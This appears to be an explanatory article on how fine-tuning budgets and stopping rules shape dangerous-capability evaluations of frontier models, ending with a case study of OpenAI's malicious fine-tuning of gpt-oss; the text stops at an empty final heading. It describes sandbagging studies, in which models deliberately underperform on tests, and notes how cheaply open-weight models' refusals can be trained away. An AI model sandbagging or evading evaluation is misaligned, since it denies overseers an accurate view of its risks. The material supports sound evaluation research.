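# Fine-tuning budgets and stopping rules in dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models

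## Fine-tuning as a way of measuring dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers, government institutes and independent testing groups run these tests on frontier models (the most capable ones of their time), usually before release. In the simplest version, the evaluator gives the model a set of tasks and counts how many it gets right. Sometimes the evaluator first trains the model further on tasks of the same kind, which is called fine-tuning. The score then depends partly on the evaluator's training budget and on when they stopped training.

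That score can affect whether a developer releases a model with its ordinary protections, adds more, or holds it back. At least a dozen developers have published frontier safety policies, their own rules for testing their most capable models and acting on the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that itself tests models, compares these policies. Their shared elements include conditions for halting deployment and capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk and at which the developer has to add stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the same arrangement for cyberattacks.

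According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a weaker finding than showing that a model can provide such help, but it is often all an evaluator has. A low score rules out a dangerous capability only if the evaluator made a serious attempt to get a high one.

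### Why prompting alone can give too low a score

Evaluators call that attempt elicitation, which means getting a model to show the best performance it can reach on a task. Falling short of that performance is under-elicitation. Many elicitation techniques don't change the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists several of these: better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, picking the best of several answers, and software that guides the model through a task in stages. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

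Prompting can still fail to bring out much of a model's ability, sometimes for mundane reasons. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 logs of nine models attempting 71 cybersecurity exercises, ten times each. One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, mostly by submitting an apology instead of an answer. The researchers concluded that they could not comment on whether that model could solve tasks it had never tried. For three other models, fewer than 75% of messages contained a tool call, when nearly all should have in that set-up. A pass rate does not distinguish such failures from a lack of ability. A small amount of fine-tuning can often fix them, and several studies have found that it undoes a model's training to refuse.

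*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would bring those answers out. A reasonable prompt cannot supply the ability itself, so it may ask for a professional translator's version but may not include a French–English dictionary. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may be a working prompt that nobody has found.

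The worst case is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team try to identify which ones. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, prompting the models and inspecting their internals, the second team classified one of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task, however, restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The first team had used fine-tuning to hide the ability, and Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging with other origins may be harder to undo.

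Fine-tuning remains the standard against which other methods of eliciting dangerous capabilities are judged. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested a technique that adjusts a model's internal state instead of its weights. On eleven password-locked models (models trained to hide an ability unless a password is in the prompt), the technique recovered 94% to 101% of the missing performance, and the paper's headline result is that it matches fine-tuning.

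Outside evaluators often cannot fine-tune a model because they can only send prompts and read replies. Fine-tuning requires white-box access, the deepest of the three levels defined in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Outside evaluators may also get very little time. UK AISI and the testing group Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

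### What happens during fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches by imitation. It takes in a trained model and a set of demonstrations, each pairing a task with a worked example of that task done well. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and before each token it assigns a probability to every candidate. The training program shows the model the task and the demonstration, and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token the demonstrator actually wrote. It then computes a loss:

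L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the task and yₜ is the token in position t of the demonstration. A token to which the model assigned probability 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it assigned 0.2 adds about 1.6. The program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the total loss, makes all those changes at once, and moves on to the next batch of demonstrations. Each such update is called a step, and a run may pass through the same demonstrations many times. The result is a copy of the model with altered weights that is more likely to answer as the demonstrator did, including making the same mistakes.

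Reinforcement learning (RL) needs tasks and a way to score attempts, but it doesn't need demonstrations. The model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt (for example, by running the model's code), and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then tries again. Greenblatt and colleagues used a simple version called expert iteration. In each round, the model made one attempt at each of 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best attempts as if they were demonstrations. They ran 50 rounds, for a total of 32,000 attempts.

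SFT needs a person or another model that can demonstrate the task well, which is a problem if the model under test may be better than any available demonstrator. RL doesn't need a demonstrator, but it does need a reliable way to recognise success and a model that sometimes produces a good answer, since otherwise training has nothing to reinforce. When Greenblatt and colleagues started RL from a model that produced random tokens, it learnt nothing.

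In either case the evaluator can pause training at intervals, test the model, and plot its score against the number of examples, steps or compute used so far. This plot is called the learning curve, and a stretch of it where further training brings no measurable gain is called a plateau. The test tasks have to come from a held-out set, which is kept out of training, because a model can memorise the answers to tasks it has trained on and score well without becoming more capable.

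*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks failure to separate tuning tasks from final-scoring tasks among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The paper is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using a handful of items for first exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final score. This advice is mainly about prompts and settings, but the argument applies with more force to changes in weights. It also applies to choosing among saved versions of a model. If an evaluator tests twenty versions on the final set and reports the best one, the score partly reflects luck. Progress checks and the final score therefore need separate held-out tasks.

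### Three budgets that are easy to confuse

The fine-tuning budget is the limit on the examples, steps, compute, money or staff time used to train the model for the evaluation. This training changes the model's weights. Two other budgets also affect the score, but without changing the weights.

One is the inference budget, the number of tokens a model may use on a single attempt, including its reasoning. In the work behind UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the tasks in a cybersecurity suite were solved only when the model could use 10 million tokens or more. For one recent model, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks it could solve 80% of the time from about 40 minutes of skilled human work to about 4 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found large gains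 beyond the usual caps in mathematics and terminal-based computing tasks, and weaker gains on some other benchmarks.

The sampling budget is the number of separate attempts at each task. Its main use is to make scores more precise, because a model's answers vary between attempts and averaging evens that out. Some evaluators use the attempts to report pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, which raises the score. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt, its average over ten attempts is about 20%, but its pass@10 is about 89%.

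Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning is informative only if the token cap and the number of attempts stay the same. Testing a well-trained model with too few tokens may also produce a flat learning curve that has nothing to do with training. Below, "budget" on its own means the fine-tuning budget.

### Stopping too early and training too long

Charnock and colleagues use the term false negative for a dangerous capability that exists but goes undetected, and false positive for one that evaluators overestimate. Fine-tuning can produce both. If evaluators stop while the model is still improving, they report too low a score, and the developer may then release the model with fewer safeguards than it needs. Training for long enough may create an ability the model lacked, which is why Greenblatt and colleagues treat very large fine-tuning runs separately from elicitation. Small runs can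 be ambiguous too. In the sandbagging game, training sometimes raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

How serious the second error is depends on who the evaluator is worried about. If outsiders can reach a model only through a service that forbids fine-tuning, an ability that appears after weeks of specialist training is little evidence of what those outsiders could do. If anyone can download the weights, or a thief might obtain them, an attacker could run the same training. Whether the attacker could afford that training then matters much more than whether it revealed the ability or taught it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) takes the cautious side, arguing that current evaluations very probably under-elicit and that one remedy is to give evaluators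 advantages that attackers lack, including the freedom to train specifically for dangerous capabilities.

Developers do not always specify which attacker they have in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one policy half marks on this point because the policy lists fine-tuning among its elicitation methods but does not tie the amount of effort to what a likely attacker would put in.

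### An invented example

Suppose a developer sets its capability threshold at a score of 65% on a dangerous task. The model scores 40% before fine-tuning and 55% when the money runs out, and its score is still rising.

The evaluator can conclude that this model, with this much training, reaches about 55%. Anyone with the weights, similar data and a similar budget could presumably do the same, and a report based on prompting alone would have underestimated what they could achieve by 15 points. The precision of the 55% estimate depends on the size of the held-out set. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 5 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 45% to 65%. The upper end nearly reaches the threshold, even without allowing for further training. With 400 tasks, the interval narrows to about 50–60%.

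The evaluator cannot conclude that the model would stay below the threshold with more training. UK AISI makes the equivalent point about inference budgets, that the score is a lower bound if the curve is still rising at the cut-off. The evaluator also cannot conclude that more training would carry the model past 65%. If the 15 points came at a steady rate, the remaining 10 would cost about two-thirds of what has been spent so far. But if the spending was split into four equal instalments that produced gains of 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, the curve is also still rising, yet the score will never exceed 56% if the gains keep halving. Both histories fit the same starting and final scores, so choosing between them means fitting a curve to the intermediate scores, which is itself uncertain.

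The two kinds of lower bound also differ because extra training changes the model, while extra tokens do not. A higher score at a larger token budget therefore still describes the same model. The 55% is a lower bound on what the model can score after fine-tuning, and the evaluator needs further tests to find out how much of the 15-point gain reflects capability the original model already had.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it comes with an account of the elicitation behind it. Here, "The model scored 55%, below the threshold of 65%" would be true but badly misleading. A usable report would also give the amount of training, the scores along the way and the fact that they had not levelled off. The developer would then know that the evaluation has not ruled the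 capability out, and could either pay for a longer run or put the stronger safeguards in place without waiting for one.

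## Choosing a budget before training starts

In the invented example, the developer stopped training at 55% because the money ran out, and had no particular reason to think the amount was right. An evaluator can set the budget beforehand by matching what a plausible attacker could spend, using a fixed share of the original training compute, training as much as the release schedule and staff allow, or committing to train until the learning curve is flat.

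### Four rules and their precedents

If the budget matches an attacker's, the score estimates what that attacker could get out of the model after obtaining its weights. UK AISI accepts this approach in principle. Its elicitation protocol distinguishes malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the domain and access to compute, but doesn't quantify any of these. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget when it tested its open-weight gpt-oss models before release.

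Any such figure is a guess, and it goes out of date. Nobody can withdraw published weights, and later attackers may have tools that did not exist when the evaluator made the estimate. For example, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the electronics company Xiaomi, accompanies the release of an RL training framework and a collection of tasks with automatic checkers, which saves anyone who reuses them the cost of building their own. Money is also a poor measure of what some attackers can do. A group with $1 million and no relevant expertise may get less from fine-tuning than a group with $20,000 and a good specialist.

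The clearest precedent for setting the budget as a fixed share of training cost is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). Under its first version, the models needing stronger safeguards included any that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, either immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. That work could include prompting and tool use as well as fine-tuning, and the policy did not require Anthropic to spend the full 1% on each evaluation. The 1% figure was in line with practice at the time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

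A budget set as a share of training compute is easy to calculate and grows with the model, but an attacker's resources do not grow with the developer's. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the model's full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour). One per cent of that is about 28,000 GPU-hours, or $56,000 at the report's assumed price of $2 each. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models, and 1% of that is $5 million. The same percentage could therefore represent a hobbyist's budget in the first case and a well-funded organisation's in the second.

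Developers have also begun to devote a larger share of compute to the later stages of training. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the total. The RL that turned the same base model into DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5%, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). By February 2026, the coding company Cursor had a model whose post-training used more compute than its pre-training, according to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). These models are commercial products with a wide range of uses, and a run aimed at one dangerous task may need far less compute. Still, an evaluator who kept to 1% today would be testing models with much less training than some developers consider worthwhile.

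Budgets based on schedule and staff are probably the most common in practice, although hardly anyone presents them as a rule. The nearest published example is a METR protocol designed for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month for the whole evaluation, including fine-tuning. Such budgets are practical, but a release date has no connection with how dangerous a model is, and outside testers may get less than a week. In 2023, Anthropic instead planned its testing schedule to allow for slow evaluations. It expected serious evaluations to take a long time because they would probably need fine-tuning. It therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that also counts better training methods) and to set its tests to trigger a factor of six before the level of concern. A model just below the trigger at one test could have four times the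 effective compute by the next, which would leave room for training to continue by another factor of 1.5 while the evaluators worked.

Training until the learning curve flattens is arguably the best way to measure what a model can reach. No developer or government institute seems to have publicly committed to this rule for dangerous-capability evaluations, but researchers routinely use versions of it. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) used the score on held-out examples to decide when to stop most of their training runs. They could not do this with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which did not allow early stopping. An outside evaluator with the same kind of access would have the same problem.

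The rule also sets no upper limit on spending. Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold between two versions of its model and reported that performance was still improving. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger MiMo model, whose score on a software engineering benchmark rose steadily from 58.4 to 72.6. An evaluator can also stop too soon, because performance sometimes stays flat early in RL until the model has learnt enough to succeed. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) found this flat period both in theory and in a small language model learning school mathematics, and doing some SFT first removed it.

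In practice, a rule to train until performance stops improving also needs a cap. The best basis for the cap is the estimate of how much fine-tuning an attacker could do, because it is the only candidate that bears on who could cause harm. If time or staff run out before the run reaches the cap, the evaluator can report how far short it fell, and the developer can decide whether to allow for the difference with a safety margin.

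### From dollars to tokens

A budget in dollars becomes a quantity of training in three steps. Suppose an evaluator has $1 million and can rent GPUs at $2 an hour:

$1,000,000 ÷ $2 = 500,000 GPU-hours

Suppose also that each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the total is:

500,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token, the estimate that *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also uses. About 2 of these go on running the model and the other 4 on working out how to change the weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters that is dense, meaning that it uses all of them for every token:

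7.2 × 10²³ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.2 trillion tokens

We can check the formula against DeepSeek's reported figures. Its V3 model needed 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so the same million dollars would have covered about 2.8 trillion tokens. With the roughly 37 billion parameters that V3 uses for each token, the formula gives 3.2 trillion, which is close enough for planning.

Both assumptions are now optimistic. The Nvidia H100, a common training GPU, has a theoretical peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 4 × 10¹⁴ means using 40% of it, while Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for pre-training and SFT. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, an article on a GPU rental company's website, puts on-demand prices at about $2 to $12 an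 hour, with a median near $3.39. Amazon charges $5.97 for capacity reserved in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). Prices for newer chips have risen more, with Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* citing increases since January of 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200.

The million dollars covers about 440 billion tokens at $3.39 an hour and 25% of peak, or about 150 billion at $5.97 and 15%. Availability can matter as much as price. On-demand capacity had sold out in early 2026, and an evaluator with only a week cannot wait for a one-year contract.

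### What runs out first

Even 150 billion tokens is far more than an evaluator could get from expert demonstrations. Suppose specialists write 10,000 demonstrations of 2,000 tokens each, and the evaluator trains on the whole set ten times, for a total of 200 million tokens. For the 100-billion-parameter model, under the original assumptions, the run takes about 83 GPU-hours and costs $170. If each demonstration takes an hour of a specialist's time at $100, writing them costs $1 million. Tripling the price of GPUs would hardly affect the total. In SFT, then, a large compute budget is weak evidence that the elicitation was thorough. The number of demonstrations and the skill of the people who wrote them are much better evidence.

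RL uses up compute far more quickly because the model must generate its own training data. Generation takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, on top of the 6 for training, and it uses the hardware less efficiently. At 10% of peak hardware performance, which is within the range Epoch AI assumes for RL, $1 million at $2 an hour covers about 220 billion tokens for the 100-billion-parameter model. *MiMo-V2.6* describes training steps in which the model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, using 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step. The $1 million would pay for 60 to 80 steps of that size.

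Those attempts also have to be useful. Many RL methods compare attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing when they all pass or all fail, and Xiaomi's system discards such groups of attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task, 16 attempts will all fail about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85). Tasks of suitable difficulty may therefore run out before compute does, and so may grading capacity. A program can often grade hacking exercises, but laboratory work may need a human grader, and a budget that would pay for millions of attempts may pay for only a few thousand human judgements.

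### A few good labels or many poor ones

Since examples are the main expense in SFT, an evaluator has to decide how good they need to be. Mallen and Belrose studied this trade-off on questions with two possible answers, where each example is a question and a label giving its answer. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and the price of a label from a small, error-prone model at $0.10. They then trained a stronger model, Llama-3 8B, on the poor labels first and the good ones second, and varied how they divided the money between the two.

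The best way to divide the budget between poor and good labels depended on its size. With $64 or less, buying only poor labels gave the highest accuracy. With $256 to $512, a mixture did best. From $1,024 upwards, buying only good labels did best. Mallen and Belrose call these regimes quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant. The table shows the pattern for three of their datasets. The last column gives the approximate share of the money spent on poor labels, calculated from the prices.

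| Budget | Accuracy | Poor labels, share of all labels | Poor labels, share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

This happens because poor labels have diminishing returns. They are right more often than chance, so at first the model learns more from ten of them than from one good label. After enough poor labels, the model has learnt most of what it can from them, including their mistakes, and the next dollar is better spent on a good label. An evaluator who can afford to reach that stage with good labels alone doesn't need poor ones.

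The dollar amounts are fictitious, and Mallen and Belrose note that real expert labels in the settings they care about cost orders of magnitude more, so the budgets are easier to read as multiples of the price of one good label. If a specialist's answer costs $100 and a poor one $10, the mixed regime runs from roughly $26,000 to $51,000, and good labels alone do best from about $102,000. These boundaries also depend on the model. Between 256 and 1,024 good examples brought out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge of a set of exam questions but did not reliably do so for the 8B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's service accepted. A small set of excellent examples may therefore be a better buy for a frontier model even on a modest budget, although Mallen and Belrose treat their evidence on larger models as weak.

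The models in this study are old, and a two-way choice is much simpler than planning a cyberattack. A demonstration of a long task can also contain many more errors than a single label. A more recent paper, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, considers putting less effort into examples and more into RL. It divides a fixed amount of compute between the stages of training. The best share for RL rises as the labels for intermediate steps become noisier. If the fine-tuning budget grows while the amount of pre-training data stays constant, the best division shifts back towards SFT. This simplified mathematical model allocates compute, not payments to experts, so it supports the direction of these shifts but not specific percentages.

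### Searches, repeats and failed runs

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator trains once with good hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each change to the weights. In practice, the evaluator has to find good settings, and a poor choice can make a capable model look incapable. AI companies spend most of their research and development compute outside final training runs, which Epoch AI estimates accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest included experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. An evaluator has less to explore, but a budget that covers only the final run is still unrealistic.

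Trying many settings on short runs takes little compute compared with a single long run. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026), a study of puzzle-solving models, compared training budgets of different sizes, and the largest ones consumed 93% of the GPU-hours spent on that stage. But the best setting for a short run may not be the best for a long one. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, tested whether small trials could guide how to divide compute in RL. The trials correctly indicated whether to put a high or low share into updating the weights, but choosing settings this way did not beat a simple baseline on held-out runs. Trials can rule out poor ranges of settings, but the evaluator still has to confirm the choice with a full-length run.

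Evaluators need to repeat training runs because training involves chance. The random seed, a number that sets things like the order of the examples, can change the result even when everything else stays the same. Mallen and Belrose generally used three seeds, and seven when one training stage had ten examples or fewer. The accuracy of one of their methods had a standard deviation between seeds of 7 points with a budget of $17, compared with 1 point at $4,097. An evaluator who relies on a single small run can therefore misjudge both the model and the settings.

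An attacker can also run several seeds and keep the best result. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of three averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or 6 points when the standard deviation is 7. An evaluator who averages three runs estimates what a typical attempt would achieve. Rescoring the best of the three on fresh held-out tasks gives a closer estimate of what a persistent attacker would achieve.

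All of this has to fit within the $1 million total. Suppose the evaluator tries twelve settings at a tenth of full length and then does three full runs with the best one. That adds up to the equivalent of 4.2 full runs, so each full run can use only about $240,000. Large-scale RL uses up the budget faster. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, single experimental runs can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which is $34,000 to $339,000 at $3.39 an hour.

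### Why one unit is not enough

The same budget in steps can allow very different amounts of training. One step of Xiaomi's RL contains about 25,000 attempts, while the 50 rounds of RL that Greenblatt and colleagues ran on their password-locked models contained 32,000 in total. Training time for the same number of steps can also differ between methods. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) compares eleven RL methods across 132 runs, and nine of the ten alternatives to the standard method took longer to train on average. The paper therefore reports scores both after a fixed number of steps and within a fixed training time.

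GPU-hours are better for comparing costs, but they depend on the hardware and on how well the software uses it. For this reason, *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* lists GPU-hours separately from the number of training examples and warns that the two are not interchangeable. The amount of compute a dollar buys depends on the date. Rising H100 contract prices cut the GPU time a fixed sum could rent by 28% between October 2025 and March 2026.

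Counting total operations avoids both problems but doesn't show how the evaluator used the compute. Wilhelm and Kao separate RL compute into generating attempts, updating the weights and scoring the attempts. When simple rules scored the attempts, using about 72% of the total for updates often gave the best training reward. When a separate model scored them, the best share was about 44–45%, partly because the grader also used compute. The best split also depended on the measure of success. Wilhelm and Kao recommend reporting the total together with these three parts. Xiaomi gives such a breakdown for its larger model, with 43.8% for attempts, 43.5% for training and 12.7% for grading.

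For a dangerous-capability evaluation, an SFT record would give the number of demonstrations, who wrote them and how many times the model trained on them. An RL record would give the number of distinct tasks, the number of attempts at each and the grading method. Both would also give the GPU-hours and the number of runs, including those the evaluator discarded.

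## OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two text-only reasoning models. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological weapons and cyberattacks, and measured its performance. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The paper is one of the few public accounts of a dangerous-capability evaluation that give both an assumed attacker budget and the resulting scores.

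Developers of other recent open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, object that a determined attacker would modify the model. They wanted to know whether such an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to High, a capability threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. They also wanted to know whether the release would give attackers much that existing open-weight models did not.

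### An attacker with seven figures to spend

Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker who has technical expertise, good RL infrastructure, the ability to collect training data in the dangerous field, and a large compute budget (for example, seven figures in US dollars of GPU time). The attacker lacks the expertise and compute to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

A seven-figure budget could mean $1 million or $9 million. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the training run for the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 GPUs, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. An attacker could buy about 24% of that compute with $1 million, or more than double the full amount with $9 million. At the upper end, the attacker could afford the final training run, but would lack the expertise to build their own gpt-oss and the money for all the experiments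 that precede that run.

Even $1 million, the lowest seven-figure sum, far exceeds the standard in Anthropic's 2023 policy. That standard is one per cent of the model's training cost, which would be about $42,000 for gpt-oss-120b.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

OpenAI used two kinds of training, both based mainly on RL. The first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on them close to 0%. With some adjustment of the settings, this did not lower its scores on general benchmarks.

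Removing a model's safeguards probably costs an attacker far less than seven figures. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team tested several open-weight models and found it trivial and cheap to remove their safeguards. She adds that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards an attack.

The second kind of training aimed to raise the model's ability in a specific field, and OpenAI made separate models for biology and cybersecurity. The biology model trained on public and internal biology datasets and practised using a web browser. The cybersecurity model practised on hacking exercises, with a command line as well as a browser. Both started from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI trained them with the RL system it uses for its own reasoning models. Few real attackers would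 have a system that good. But gpt-oss had already gone through extensive RL, so Wallace and colleagues expected improvements in specific areas and no dramatic change in general ability.

### Biology: large gains where the model had refused

OpenAI used four main biology tests. One asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Another is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. The other two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, ask what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA uses published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench uses ones that experts wrote up from their own work, so a model cannot find them online.

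The main comparison was with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3, meaning one trained not to refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The model scores in this table come from PaperNotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an automated summary of the paper. The expert baselines come from the paper itself and OpenAI's model card.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b before | After fine-tuning | o3 | Expert baseline |
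|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | 0.0% | 71.5% | 72.0% | about 20% |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 80% |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5% | 28.2% | 39.2% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0% | 25.7% | 32.2% | 36.4% |

The original model scored 0% because it refused to answer. Removing refusals alone raised the score to 62.5%, so most of the rise to 71.5% was not a gain in skill. On the two troubleshooting tests, where refusals were not an obstacle, the full training added only 1.7 and 2.7 points.

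Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals. According to PaperNotes' figures, the extra biology training then added between 0.3 and 4.6 points on the four tests. The extra training slightly lowered the score on three of four other automated tests, which OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

How the fine-tuned model compares with experts depends heavily on which experts and which test are used. On tacit knowledge, it scored well above an individual expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but below a group of experts giving its most common answer to each question (80%). On ProtocolQA, it scored below the median expert (42%). TroubleshootingBench has only 52 questions, so a score of 26% has a standard error of about 6 points if we treat the questions as a sample of all those the experts might have written.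 The 6.5-point gap between the fine-tuned model and o3 on that test is therefore weak evidence by itself.

OpenAI's two documents also disagree about tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3, while the model card puts o3 first. The results come from slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the disagreement. On SecureBio's automated tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. SecureBio's wider assessment, which included longer tasks and manual testing, found it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

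The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model, but on most tests at least one other model came close. OpenAI initially compared it mainly with a version of DeepSeek R1. Two stronger models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the work, and OpenAI cites them in concluding that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what was openly available. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

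### Cybersecurity: little gain from 264 challenges

OpenAI trained the cybersecurity model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver typically has to exploit a vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text. These were at high-school or college level, or had no assigned level. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final score. It used Cybench, a public set of similar challenges, as a held-out set for early stopping, after removing a few that overlapped with its other sets. OpenAI also blocked websites that contained solutions.

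The training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the confidence interval of the original model's score. The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card. Those scores are pass@12, based on 16 attempts at each challenge. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks where an attack takes several linked steps, and every model scored 0% without hints. OpenAI had no human baseline for cybersecurity, but it expected a professional to solve all five networks and most of the challenges.

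Removing refusals and adding browsing had helped most in biology, but neither helped on these tasks. The original model never refused them, and 74% of the time the fine-tuned model didn't try to use its browser. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

Wallace and colleagues then tried several other methods. They used SFT on successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3, and repeated it after gpt-oss had reworded those solutions. They also added scaffolding (software around the model) that had the model propose several next actions and choose the best one. None of the methods added more than four points. Allowing more attempts raised the pass@k score slowly, and they estimated that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts per challenge.

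OpenAI did not find the small gain surprising, because gpt-oss had already had so much training in working as an agent. However, a training set that was too small would produce the same result. gpt-oss-120b is cheap to train because it uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. If GPUs cost $2 an hour and run at 10% of peak performance during RL, $1 million pays for about 4.3 trillion tokens. Spread over 264 challenges, that is about 16 billion tokens each, or 160,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens. At a tenth of that efficiency, the same money would still pay for 16,000 attempts at every challenge.

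A model would almost certainly have learnt all it could from 264 challenges long before using up a seven-figure compute budget, so this part of the experiment probably could not have tested such a budget, however much OpenAI was willing to spend. An attacker with that much money could pay specialists to write new challenges. To test whether more challenges would have helped, OpenAI could have trained on 66, 132 and 264 of them and compared the scores on Cybench. If the scores were still rising at 264, the shortage of challenges was holding the model back. Wallace and colleagues report no such comparison.

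### What OpenAI has not published

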